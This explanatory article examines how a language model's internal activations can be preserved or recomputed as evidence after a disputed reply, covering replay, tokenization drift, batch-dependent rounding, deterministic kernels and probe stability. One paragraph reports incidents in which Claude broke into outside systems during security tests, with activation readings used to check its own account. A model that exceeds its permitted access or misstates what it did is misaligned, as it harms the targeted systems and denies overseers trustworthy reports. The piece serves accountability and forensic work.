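# Preserving and reproducing a language model's internal activations as evidence after a disputed output

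## What it takes to recover a model's internal state

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Each prediction takes a long calculation, whose intermediate results make up the model's internal state. Researchers can read some things from these numbers, such as signs that a model is about to invent a fact, so the numbers interest regulators, courts, and the companies that run the models when they investigate a reply. Servers do not normally keep them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks the evidence that an AI system leaves behind by how fast it disappears. The working memory of the chips that run the model comes first, because a server may overwrite it within a single request. The paper calls recovering that memory afterwards "largely aspirational" with current tools. If nobody recorded the numbers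 at the time, an investigator has to compute them again.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems during security tests. Anthropic applied two interpretability tools to the stored transcripts to compare what the model had written with what its internal activations suggested, and judged the readings inconclusive on their own. Anthropic had both the transcripts and the models, but an outsider disputing an output usually has a transcript at most. The two sides have little reason to argue over what a reading proves about a model's honesty until they agree that the activations match those behind the disputed output.

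Suppose a company runs a chatbot on a model rented from an AI provider, and a user asks about a named firm. The model's context, the text it has to work from, is 2,000 tokens long (a token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one). It contains the company's standing instructions, a few news articles that a search tool fetched, and the user's question. The 500-token reply includes a sentence stating that a court convicted the firm of fraud. The firm denies that it was ever convicted and threatens to sue. Someone now wants to know what was happening inside the model when it produced that sentence.

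### How a model produces a reply

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with its ID, a number in a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a list of numbers for each ID and passes the lists through a series of layers. Each layer updates a token's list by combining it with information from the tokens before it. The weights, fixed numbers learned in training that define a particular model, determine how the layer combines them. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. In modern models an activation has 4,096 entries or more. With 4,096 entries, a model with 32 layers computes about 330 million such numbers for the 2,500 tokens of the fraud example.

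The last layer's activation gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a sampler picks one of them as the next piece of the reply. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, who study how to check that a provider ran the model it advertised, set out the procedure that most current serving software follows. The sampler throws away all but the *k* highest-scoring tokens (top-k), then all those outside the smallest group whose probabilities add up to *p* (top-p). To each surviving score it adds random noise, and it takes the largest total:

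next token = the *i* with the largest *s*ᵢ + *T* · *z*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and *z*ᵢ is a random number determined by the seed, the starting value of the random number generator. At temperature zero, the server always chooses the token with the highest score. A higher temperature increases the chance of choosing less likely tokens. The server appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until the reply ends.

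The server processes the 2,000 tokens of context in one pass, called prefill, which also produces the first token of the reply. It then generates the other 499 tokens one at a time, in a phase called decode. In both phases, it stores intermediate results called keys and values for each token in a KV cache, so each decode step only has to process the newest token. The server also processes many users' requests together in a batch to make full use of its chips. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes how modern systems use continuous batching, in which requests can join or leave at any step, so the batch around a given reply keeps changing while the model generates it.

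All these numbers are stored in a particular format, and formats with fewer bits round more coarsely. The fp32 format uses 32 bits per number, while fp16 and bf16 use 16. Operators who want to save more memory quantize weights or caches, which means storing them in 8 or 4 bits.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as truth or harm, from an activation. The simplest design multiplies each number in the activation by a learned coefficient, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold to give a yes-or-no verdict. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) supplies several probes with a plug-in for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. One probe reads a single layer's activation at the last token of the prompt and estimates, before the model has written anything, how likely it is to hallucinate. Another scores an agent's next step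 for the risk that it follows an instruction an attacker planted in a tool result. The plug-in is needed because vLLM by itself gives no access to activations. An operator that never installed such a tool therefore has no readings to hand over.

### Replay

Recomputing activations is possible because a layer lets each token draw on earlier tokens and never on later ones, a restriction that *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of KV-cache management, lists under its usual name, causal masking. The activation *a* at layer *l* for the *n*th token therefore depends on the weights *W* and on the tokens up to that point, and on nothing that came afterwards:

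*a*(*l*, *n*) = *F*ₗ(*W*; *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ)

An investigator who has the weights and all 2,500 tokens can replay the run by feeding the tokens in at once, as a single long prompt, and obtain the activation of every layer at every position. Prefill and decode perform the same mathematical operations, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, and prefill often processes three to five times as many tokens in the same time, so a replay takes less computing time than writing the reply did. The activations that led to the word "convicted" are at the token before it, from which the model predicted it. The last token of the reply normally never went through the layers during the original run, because the server had nothing left to predict.

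*NovaFabric* (2026), a design for tamper-evident records of AI agents' runs, uses the word "replay" differently. It separates re-execution, which runs the recorded inputs through a live model and may produce a different output, from reconstruction out of sealed records, where a stored response can be used instead of running the model. A replay of activations falls somewhere between these, because the model runs again, but on a text that is already complete and without sampling.

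### Authorship and internal state

The firm's complaint can raise the questions of whether this model produced this text and what its internal state was while it did so. Answering these questions requires different records.

Recovering the internal state does not require the sampling settings. Temperature, top-k, top-p and the seed act on the scores after the last layer has finished, so they affect later activations only through the token they select, which the record already contains. If the operator logged all 2,500 token IDs, losing the seed does not affect the replay.

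The sampling seed is useful for checking whether the model wrote the disputed output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes rerunning the sampler with the recorded seed and settings and counting the positions where its token differs from the one in the transcript. One prefill pass over the context and reply produces the scores for every position, so a single run can both recover the activations and check authorship if the records for both survive. Without the sampling records, an investigator has to rely on weaker statistical tests of authorship.

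A replay alone cannot show that the transcript is genuine, because a model will process any text it is given. If the chatbot wrote "acquitted" and somebody changed it to "convicted" before the transcript reached the court, replaying the altered text would still return a full set of activations for a sentence the model never wrote. Karvonen and colleagues raise the same objection to fingerprints, the short summaries of activations that schemes such as *TOPLOC* (2025) have a provider store so that others can check a later replay against them. A dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the model, and store fingerprints that match. In their terms, a match establishes "reconstructability" but leaves "generation authenticity" open. Any finding about internal state therefore holds only if the model processed these tokens in this order.

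### The parts a replay needs

In a deployed system, a replay needs more than the weights and tokens in the formula above. Each of those consists of several items, and the function *F* also includes steering and the inference stack, which is the hardware, software, settings and number formats that the operator used to run the model.

| What the investigator needs | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
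| The exact weights | The activations belong to a different model, and a probe trained on the original may misread them |
| Any adapter (a small set of extra weights trained on top of the model) | The replay shows the base model, without whatever the extra training changed |
| The system prompt, meaning the operator's standing instructions | Every activation in the reply changes, since each depends on all the tokens before it |
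| Retrieved documents and tool results, as delivered that day | The investigator substitutes today's versions, which may not contain the claim in dispute |
| Hidden reasoning | The text that came immediately before the visible reply is missing |
| A log of what the server truncated, cleared or summarised | The replay includes text that the model never processed |
| The tokenizer and chat template, or better, the token IDs | The same words turn into different tokens |
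| Any steering | The replay computes the state of an unsteered model |
| The inference stack | The numbers come out close to the originals but not equal to them |

Different parties hold these parts. Dehghantanha and Homayoun sort investigations by how much the investigator can access, and their scheme fits the fraud example well. The firm has only a copy of the reply. The company that runs the chatbot has the instructions, the search results and the logs, if it kept them. The provider has the weights. Weights are stable and easy for their holder to copy, but the provider may update or retire the model without notice between the incident and the investigation. Nobody outside can then tell whether the model under examination is the one that wrote the reply.

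The token sequence is harder to recover, because a saved chat is often not the text that the model processed. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the assembled context second only to chip memory in how quickly it disappears, since it is usually lost when the request ends unless the operator logs it. Repeating a search that supplied part of the context is a poor substitute for a log, because document stores change as people add, remove and re-index material. If a newspaper has corrected a story since the original search, the new search will return the corrected version.

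Hidden reasoning is even harder to get. Many current models write out their reasoning before they reply, and it takes up room in the context like any other text. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, customers receive at most a summary written by a different model, and by default the newest Claude models return no readable reasoning. The reply also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form. The customer sends it back with later messages, and Anthropic's server decrypts it to rebuild the prompt. An operator that stored complete responses would therefore have the full reasoning, but only the provider could decrypt it. An Anthropic support article adds that, for some accounts, the server rejects a request if anyone has changed the instructions, tools or messages that came before an encrypted block, so it can apparently detect changes to the context.

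OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning, but it reports the number of reasoning tokens, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands according to its guide *Reasoning models*. The sample response in that guide used 1,024 reasoning tokens. If the chatbot had reasoned at that length before it wrote about the firm, the full sequence would be 3,524 tokens long, and the reported count would show that more than a quarter of it was missing from the transcript.

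An investigator can also replay text that was no longer in the model's context when it wrote the disputed output. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that deletes the oldest tool results on the server, before the prompt reaches the model, once a conversation passes a chosen length. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a feature that replaces older turns with a summary written on the server. OpenAI's version of compaction returns the condensed context as an encrypted item, "not intended to be human-interpretable". A 2,000-token exchange is unlikely to trigger any of these features. In a long agent session, though, the user's saved copy may still include a news article that the server removed an hour before the disputed sentence. Replaying that copy would produce activations computed with the article in context, although the model wrote the sentence without it.

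Even a complete and accurate text does not fully determine the tokens, because most vocabularies offer several ways to spell the same string. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a vLLM post written with the makers of the training framework Agent Lightning, gives the example of "HAVING", which a model may produce as H and AVING and the tokenizer may later split into HAV and ING. Dong and Qin (2026) measured how often this happens in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* They had four open models answer arithmetic problems, 2,048 replies per model and setting, then decoded the replies to text and encoded them again. Up to 5.2% of the smallest model's replies came back as a different token sequence; for the other three models the figure never passed 0.4%. At most 0.08% of all tokens changed, and an affected reply had 2.6 changed tokens on average. In most cases the tokenizer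 had merged pieces that the model produced separately, which also shifts the position of every later token. These rates are low, but the fraud dispute depends on one sentence, and an average over thousands of replies cannot show whether the particular token a probe reads is the one the model produced.

Rebuilding the conversation from its parts introduces more errors. A chat template adds fixed wording and markers around each turn before the text reaches the model, and the same Llama model can have different templates in different software. In a handful of cases that Dong and Qin constructed, reapplying the template left the text unchanged in 2 of 6, and rewriting a tool call from its parsed form changed the call's text in all 9. According to vLLM, the parser may alter spacing or correct the model's mistakes. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that the template for the Qwen models can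 delete a marker that opened an earlier stretch of reasoning. Storing the token IDs themselves avoids these errors, and vLLM has returned them on request since version 0.10.2. In the fraud example, the token IDs are 2,500 whole numbers, about ten kilobytes.

None of these records show whether the model was steered. To steer a model, an operator adds a vector to its activations at chosen layers while it runs, for instance to make it follow instructions more closely. In the plug-in by Ko and colleagues, a configuration file sets the method, strength, layers and vector, but a single request can override the file. An investigator therefore needs the file, the settings for the disputed request and a copy of the vector.

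A mismatch in the inference stack is harder to notice, because the replay runs normally and its numbers look right. Computers round after each addition, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*), and different chips and programs add in different orders. The resulting differences aren't always small. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B through two legitimate implementations, the largest discrepancies were of the same order of magnitude as those from storing the KV cache in 8 bits. The order of the additions can also depend on how many other users' requests shared the batch, which a transcript doesn't record.

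## One prompt run a thousand times: why servers give different numbers

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a September 2025 experiment that shows how much the batch can change a model's output. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times to Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba has published. The lab set the temperature to zero, so identical scores would have produced identical replies. It got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times.

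All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about where Feynman was born, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The 992 must have diverged from one another many times in the rest of their 1,000 tokens, since no single text occurred more than 78 times. Replaying the recorded tokens avoids this drift, but the numbers the model computes before selecting each token can still differ.

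### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most of these numbers in a kind of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits, so sums are often rounded and the order of addition can change the total. The lab illustrates the rounding with an imaginary format that keeps three decimal digits. Both 1230 and 23.4 fit exactly, but their sum, 1253.4, needs five digits and is rounded to 1250. Adding another 23.4 gives 1273.4, which rounds to 1270. Adding the two small numbers first gives 46.8, and 1230 + 46.8 = 1276.8, which rounds to 1280.

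Real formats keep more digits than this, but bf16 still keeps few. It has 7 bits for the digits of a number, against 10 in fp16 and 23 in fp32 (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*), and it stores 1.00012 as exactly 1. More bits reduce the problem but don't remove it. Thinking Machines Lab took eight numbers whose true sum is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders in Python's ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, and got 102 different answers.

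When a language model multiplies an activation of 4,096 entries by a matrix of weights, the chip adds up 4,096 products for every number in the result. This happens several times in each layer.

### Threads and batches

Rounding makes the total depend on the order of addition, but a program that always added in the same order would always get the same total. A common explanation for why the order changes is that a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large models, runs thousands of threads at once and adds their results as they finish, in an unpredictable order. Yuan and colleagues gave this explanation in a passage that Thinking Machines Lab quotes as typical. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) still listed thread scheduling among the causes a few months later.

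The lab tested the idea by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU in bf16. Every result was identical to the last bit, even though the GPU used many threads each time.

GPUs have an instruction called an atomic add, whose result depends on which core finishes first. It guarantees that every core's contribution reaches the total, but not in what order. A language model rarely needs it, because there are usually enough separate totals to compute that each core can work out whole ones by itself. Where there are too few, the program can split a sum of 100 numbers, for example, into five sums of 20 and then combine the five results in a fixed order. A typical forward pass (one trip of the tokens through all the layers) contains no atomic adds. The one common operation that is much slower without them is part of training.

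The thread explanation may still hold for models with adapters. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation page says that the server's deterministic mode computes one step of a LoRA adapter (a common type) in eight fixed chunks "instead of with atomics", which implies that the ordinary mode uses atomic adds for this step. An investigator replaying a model with such an adapter in the ordinary mode might then get slightly different numbers on each run, even with nobody else using the server.

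For the rest of the model, the order of addition depends on the shape of the batch. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. Libraries contain several kernels for the same operation because the fastest way to divide the work depends on its size. With a large batch, each core can take its own block of the output and compute each sum in full. With a small batch this would leave cores idle, so the library may switch to a split-K kernel, which divides each sum among several cores and then combines the partial sums. It may also switch to a hardware instruction that adds in a different order internally. Either change alters the points at which the chip rounds.

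A single matrix multiplication can give different results at different batch sizes. The lab multiplied a row of 4,096 numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first row in a batch of 2,048. Mathematically, the other rows have no effect on the first, yet its results differed by up to 1,669 between the two runs. (The test numbers were large, with individual products of up to a million.) Rerunning the script gives the same difference, since the results are repeatable at each batch size.

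On a working server, the size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. If exactly the same requests arrived in the same way, the server would compute the same numbers, but no user controls what the others send. The lab expects the same behaviour from servers that run on ordinary processors or on Google's TPU chips. According to *Detent* (2026), a design for removing this dependence on the batch, the batch affects how many pieces the attention kernel splits its sums into, how wide its blocks are and, when several GPUs share a model, which algorithm combines their partial results. In the fraud example, the batch could have changed between any two of the 499 decode steps, so the original run may have added its numbers in many different orders.

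These differences alter a word only where two candidate tokens are nearly tied. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between the two highest scores at 2.6 million positions. About 1% of the gaps were below 0.1 and roughly 1 in 10,000 were below 0.001, while the typical gap was between 4 and 19. That fits the Feynman replies, which were identical for 102 tokens and then diverged at a near tie. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 350 prompts given to a Llama model one at a time and then again under load. Most replies matched for hundreds of tokens, but once one token changed, the texts rarely converged again.

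Matching text is weak evidence that the numbers matched. Fu and colleagues ran prompts 50 times each in batches with other questions and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its candidate tokens. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The scores used to calculate them varied by about the same amount everywhere, but the formula that turns scores into probabilities shrinks differences near 0 and 1. If the model was almost certain of the word "convicted", a replay would closely reproduce its probability even if the internal numbers had shifted as much there as anywhere else in the reply.

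### Batch-invariant kernels and what they cost

Thinking Machines Lab removed the effect by rewriting the three operations that involve long sums so that each always adds in the same order.

Normalization, which rescales each activation using a sum over its entries, was the easiest operation to make batch-invariant. The new kernel keeps each token's sum on a single core, even when a small batch leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, the lab compiled one kernel, used it for every shape, and measured a speed loss of about 20% against NVIDIA's standard library. Gond and colleagues later measured a much larger loss on a matrix shaped like those in Llama-3.1-8B, where the batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion operations per second and the standard library reached 527 trillion.

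Attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, was harder. Its sums run over the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, some of which may be in the KV cache while others arrive in the same pass. Suppose a kernel adds in blocks of 32, with 80 entries in the cache and 48 new ones. The cached entries take three blocks and the new ones two if they are handled separately, but all 128 fit in four blocks if they arrive together, so the additions are grouped differently. The lab's version writes the new entries into the cache first and then reads everything from there in one layout. It also fixes the size of the pieces when several cores share a long sum. A standard kernel using four pieces divides 1,000 entries into lots of 250, and it cuts in different places if the number of pieces changes. With a fixed size of 256, there are always three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

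With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. To measure the slowdown, the lab sent 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each to a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU. Standard vLLM took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with an improved attention kernel took 42.

SGLang, another widely used open-source serving program, adopted the kernels within weeks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34.35% with SGLang's two faster attention options, compared with 61.5% for the lab (42 seconds against 26). The comparison is rough because the two groups timed different workloads. The SGLang developers also had to change how the server splits long prompts. It had been filling each chunk to the limit of 8,192 tokens, so where it split one user's prompt depended on the length of another's.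 They moved the splits to fixed multiples of 2,048 tokens, and recommended the finished mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

Gond and colleagues object that batch-invariant kernels slow every request to provide a property that few requests need. In their tests, SGLang's deterministic mode reduced throughput by 24% to 36%. If one request in a batch requires determinism, the whole batch has to use the slower kernels. The server produced 931 tokens per second with eleven ordinary requests, but about 415 when one of the eleven required determinism.

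LLM-42, the alternative from Gond and colleagues, lets the server decode at full speed in whatever batches the traffic produces and checks the result afterwards. Every few dozen tokens, the server runs the newest tokens through the model again in a window of fixed size, padded with dummy tokens if there are too few. Most kernels treat all inputs of the same shape alike, so this second pass gives the same numbers when repeated. If the second pass picks the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. Otherwise, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, uses the second pass's choice for the next one, and resumes decoding from there. When one request in eleven required determinism, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second. In the worst case that they tested, where all 4,096 requests required determinism, the server had to recompute about 11% of the tokens.

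After each check in LLM-42, the server overwrites the cache entries from decoding with those from the second pass. The rest of the reply then builds on a state that an investigator could recompute on the same type of GPU, given the same windows.

The overhead of determinism may depend mostly on engineering effort. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes two attention kernels for decoding, designed to add in the same order so that the server can switch between them, and calls the remaining overhead negligible. Most operators still have to turn determinism on, and vLLM's page labels its deterministic mode as beta.

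### Replaying decoded text

Apart from any effect of other users, a replay also differs from the original run because the server wrote the reply one token at a time, while the investigator feeds it back in one piece. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether vLLM and SGLang compute the same numbers both ways. They had each server write 128 tokens after prompts of 257, 8,192 and 32,768 tokens. For each of the 128 positions, they then gave a separate copy of the server the prompt plus the reply up to that point, and compared the complete list of next-token scores bit for bit. This gave 384 comparisons per set-up, all with bf16 models on one type of GPU.

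A second test compared the scores for the same prompts run alone and in batches of two, four and eight. The table gives the number of exact matches in both tests for two small open models, Llama3.1-8B and Gemma3-4B. FA3 and Triton are alternative sets of attention kernels.

| Server and mode | Batch test, Llama (of 296) | Batch test, Gemma (of 296) | Prefill against decode, Llama (of 384) | Prefill against decode, Gemma (of 384) |
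|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default (FA3) | 177 | 70 | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FA3 | 296 | 193 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 296 | 242 | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, default (FA3) | 156 | 81 | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FA3 | 296 | 206 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 296 | 256 | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 296 | 296 | 384 | 384 |

The fraud replay resembles the prefill-decode test. On a default vLLM server, prefill and decode gave identical scores for Llama at 53 of 384 positions, or about one in seven. Qin and colleagues compared the scores computed after the last layer, so each mismatch means that the calculations diverged somewhere on the way to those scores. A mismatch can be as small as one bit, and the counts do not show whether the differences were large enough to change a probe's result.

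The deterministic modes did much better on Llama, with one exception. Under the same mode, SGLang matched all 384 positions with one attention option but only 3 with the other, Triton, which uses different numerical algorithms for prefill and decode. Prefill produces the first token of each reply in both runs, and there were three prompts, which would account for the 3 matches. An investigator who learns that the operator ran SGLang in deterministic mode would still need to know which attention kernels it used.

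On Gemma, all four deterministic set-ups failed in every category. Some of Gemma's attention layers attend only to a limited window of recent tokens. Whether the FA3 kernel applies that window depends on a length limit for the whole batch, and this changes how the kernel divides up the sums. Qin and colleagues say such mismatches aren't necessarily bugs, since the modes may be working as their developers intended. vLLM's developers list Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3 among their tested models, and they left out the prefill-decode test for one model with this type of attention.

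Vosti, Qin and colleagues' server, uses kernels that do not depend on the batch or phase, and has machine-checked proofs that scheduling and caching leave the scores unchanged. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven Llama and Gemma models. It runs on only one GPU and is slower than the two default servers and SGLang's deterministic mode.

Many servers reuse cache entries for text that several requests share, so the entries for the chatbot company's standing instructions may come from an earlier customer's request. With default vLLM, a fresh run matched one that reused a cached beginning in 3 of 14 Llama comparisons. When the server cut the same prompt into chunks of different sizes, the results matched in 49 of 90 comparisons.

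Switching to a deterministic mode after the dispute has begun is therefore of limited use to an investigator. The replays would all match each other, which helps if two experts have to check each other's work. But they probably wouldn't match the original run unless the server was already in deterministic mode when the model wrote the reply.

The alternative is to recreate the original conditions. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) identifies what has to stay fixed for two runs to agree exactly: the attention implementation, the GPU model, the phase (prefill or decode), the batch size, and the number of GPUs sharing the calculation. In its vLLM experiments, some groups of batch sizes gave identical results in decode, though these groups became rarer as texts grew longer. An approximate record of the batch size might therefore sometimes be enough. Gond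 and colleagues found that the results of most kernels depend on the size of the batch, not its contents. An operator that logged the batch size at each step could in principle replay the reply token by token among dummy requests, without keeping any other customer's text. Nobody has demonstrated this on a disputed reply, and it would be slower than a single prefill.

Preserving the KV cache would be another way to keep a replay close to the original. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) compared live decoding with a single prefill of the same text, then swapped the caches between the two runs in both directions. The divergence followed the cache, so much of the difference between a replay and the original seems to come from the stored keys and values.

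### Other GPUs and reasoning models

Holding the batch fixed does not help if the replay runs on different hardware. For *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, combining two types of NVIDIA GPU (the A100 and the L40S), two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

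Reasoning models varied most. When a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model answered 30 competition problems in bf16, the standard deviation across the 12 set-ups was about 9 percentage points for accuracy and about 9,000 tokens for answer length. On a larger set of mathematics problems, more than 90% of its answers diverged at some point in bf16, against 2.2% in fp32. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the small gaps in probability between the leading candidates for the next token in such models. In one of their examples, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there. Reasoning models also write more tokens, so near-ties occur more often in their answers.

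The number of GPUs matters because a large model is often spread over several, which have to add up their partial results. Two GPUs have only one addition to make between them, so the order can't vary. Outputs tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two. On release, SGLang's deterministic mode worked with only one or two GPUs.

The evidence on which batch sizes are safest is mixed. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation in smaller batches, while Fu and colleagues saw variation grow with batch size on all four chips they tried. Both results may be correct, because Yuan and colleagues compared different GPU counts at each batch size, while Fu and colleagues compared repeated runs on one GPU.

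Computing in fp32 can make different GPUs produce the same text even when the underlying numbers differ. Yuan and colleagues built a tool called LayerCast, which stores the weights in bf16 but does the arithmetic in fp32. Cooper and colleagues tested it on the A100, L40S and H100. With ordinary bf16, between 31% and 100% of replies differed between at least two of the three GPUs, depending on the model and task. With LayerCast, the share was never above 0.51%. But the gap between the top two scores was exactly equal at only 4.0% of positions between the A100 and the L40S, and at 2.3% between either of them and the H100, so an investigator who compared only the replies would have missed most of the differences.

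Part of the difference comes from the hardware. NVIDIA's GPUs have special units for matrix multiplication, and each generation rounds differently, in ways NVIDIA does not document. Cooper and colleagues avoided these units and fixed the order of addition, which made the main matrix multiplications identical on all three GPUs. They had not replaced the attention kernels, and the H100 still gave slightly different scores from the other two at about 90% of positions. If a provider has retired the GPUs that served the disputed reply, a replay on newer ones will probably not match bit for bit.

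Cooper and colleagues also found a mismatch that arithmetic didn't cause. Llama-3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt, so when a series of tests ran past midnight, the models received different tokens on the two days. For that reason alone, up to 37.6% of the replies seemed to differ between GPUs. The researchers had to hold the date constant to get meaningful measurements, and anyone who rebuilds a prompt from its template months later has to do the same.

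### Mixture-of-experts models

Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman experiment, is a mixture-of-experts model, a type in which the batch can affect the result in additional ways. In each layer, a router scores a set of small networks called experts and sends the token to the few that score highest. The layer's output is the weighted sum of those experts' outputs.

*Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton* (2026) explains that the server groups the tokens in a batch by expert, so the size of each expert's matrix multiplication depends on how many tokens the router sent there. Two batches with the same number of requests can therefore lead to multiplications of different sizes, depending on what other users wrote. *Detent* adds that the usual kernel for this step looks up its settings in a table by the number of tokens in the batch. Some designs also cap the number of tokens an expert may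 accept. Qin and colleagues point out that one token's calculation can then depend directly on the others in its batch, apart from any effect of rounding.

Rounding itself can have larger effects in these models. If two experts have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which of them the router picks, and different weights then produce part of the activation. *IsoMoE* (Gu, Wang et al., 2026) studied this on machines that split the experts between a GPU and a CPU. Introducing differences the size of rounding errors into most of the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B changed the chosen experts in 15.8% of routing decisions. Moving the router to fp32 lowered this only to 13.5%. Most of the swaps occurred where the scores were nearly equal. This model uses the eight highest-scoring experts for each token, so the one that changes is typically the eighth, which has the smallest weight in the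 sum.

Exact repetition is possible for these models too. With the lab's kernels, all 1,000 replies from Qwen3-235B were identical, and vLLM's list of tested models now includes several mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Reproducing a reply that a server produced in its default mode is harder. The operator would have to log how many tokens each expert received in every layer at every step, or keep the other customers' text. A log of batch sizes would not be enough, because the shapes also depend on which experts the other customers' tokens went to.

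## One probe on many server settings: how far a reading moves

A probe reduces thousands of numbers to a yes or a no, so it can give the same verdict on a replay even if the replayed activations differ slightly from the originals. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, September 2026) measures how often the verdict stays the same. Khatri trained probes on activations from one server setting, ran them on activations from others, and compared the verdicts for each text.

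The study used three small open models with about 4 to 8 billion weights, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The probes had to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and spam text messages from ordinary ones. A third set of texts, the 817 questions of the TruthfulQA benchmark, had no yes-or-no labels, and the study used it only to compare activations. Each model processed every text under every combination of three batch sizes (4, 8 and 16) and three number formats (fp32, bf16 and fp16), then generated 20 tokens at temperature zero. Khatri saved the activations after the third layer and at half, three quarters and the full depth of each model. At each depth, the study kept the activations at the last token of the prompt and at the 5th, 10th and 20th tokens of the reply.

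Every combination of model, task, format, depth and position had its own probes, in three designs: a linear probe and two small neural networks. All were trained on activations from batches of 4. Of the 864 probes, the 96 for Gemma in fp16 were useless because some of Gemma's activations exceed 65,504, the largest number fp16 can hold, and became invalid values that spread through the rest of the calculation. An investigator who replayed Gemma in fp16 would get no usable activations from the middle of the model onwards. The results below come from the other 768 probes.

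### How far the activations moved

Khatri measured the change between two runs as the length of the difference between their activations, divided by the length of the activation itself. The table gives the median change at the last token of the prompt when only the batch size differed.

| Model | fp32 | fp16 | bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.17% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 0.13% | 1.0% |
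| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00005% | unusable | 0.49% |

The bf16 changes are nearly eight times as large as the fp16 ones, as expected from fp16's three extra binary digits, which make its rounding steps 2³ = 8 times finer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Yuan and colleagues, reports a similar gap in how much the probability of the leading token varied with batch size. It varied 5 to 11 times as much in bf16 as in fp16, depending on the model, the task and the number of GPUs.

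All of Gemma's runs used the same type of GPU, so the effects of batch size and number format can be compared directly. Changing the batch size in bf16 moved its activations by 0.49%, and switching from fp32 to bf16 at a fixed batch size moved them by 0.44%. For this model, a bf16 replay with the wrong batch size therefore differs from the original about as much as an fp32 replay would. The two 8-billion-weight models showed the same pattern, but their fp32 versions did not fit on the usual GPU and ran on a different type, so their comparison mixes the effects of format and GPU type.

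The changes had no consistent direction. In all 224 cases that Khatri checked in the 16-bit formats, the activations at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 were about equally far from one another, as they would be if each batch size produced its own independent rounding error. If larger batches pushed activations steadily one way, the distance between 4 and 16 would be roughly the sum of the other two distances. The errors also grew little through the model. Deeper layers were typically 1.6 times as noisy as the third layer, so a probe on a late layer is affected only slightly more than one on an early layer.

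### Verdicts that changed

Khatri counted changed verdicts by running the same probe on both runs in each of 174 pairs. The two runs in a pair differed in batch size, format or both. This part of the study used probes trained in fp32 that read the last layer. The percentages below cover all three models and all three probe designs.

| Token the probe reads | All texts | Replies with matching tokens | Replies with different tokens |
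|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th token of the reply | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th token of the reply | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th token of the reply | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the prompt, where both runs had read the same text, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. The split in that row only concerns what the models wrote afterwards. Later in the reply, the rate depended almost entirely on whether the two runs had written the same words. It stayed between 0.12% and 0.15% when they had, but reached 12.9%, or about one verdict in eight, by the 20th token when they hadn't.

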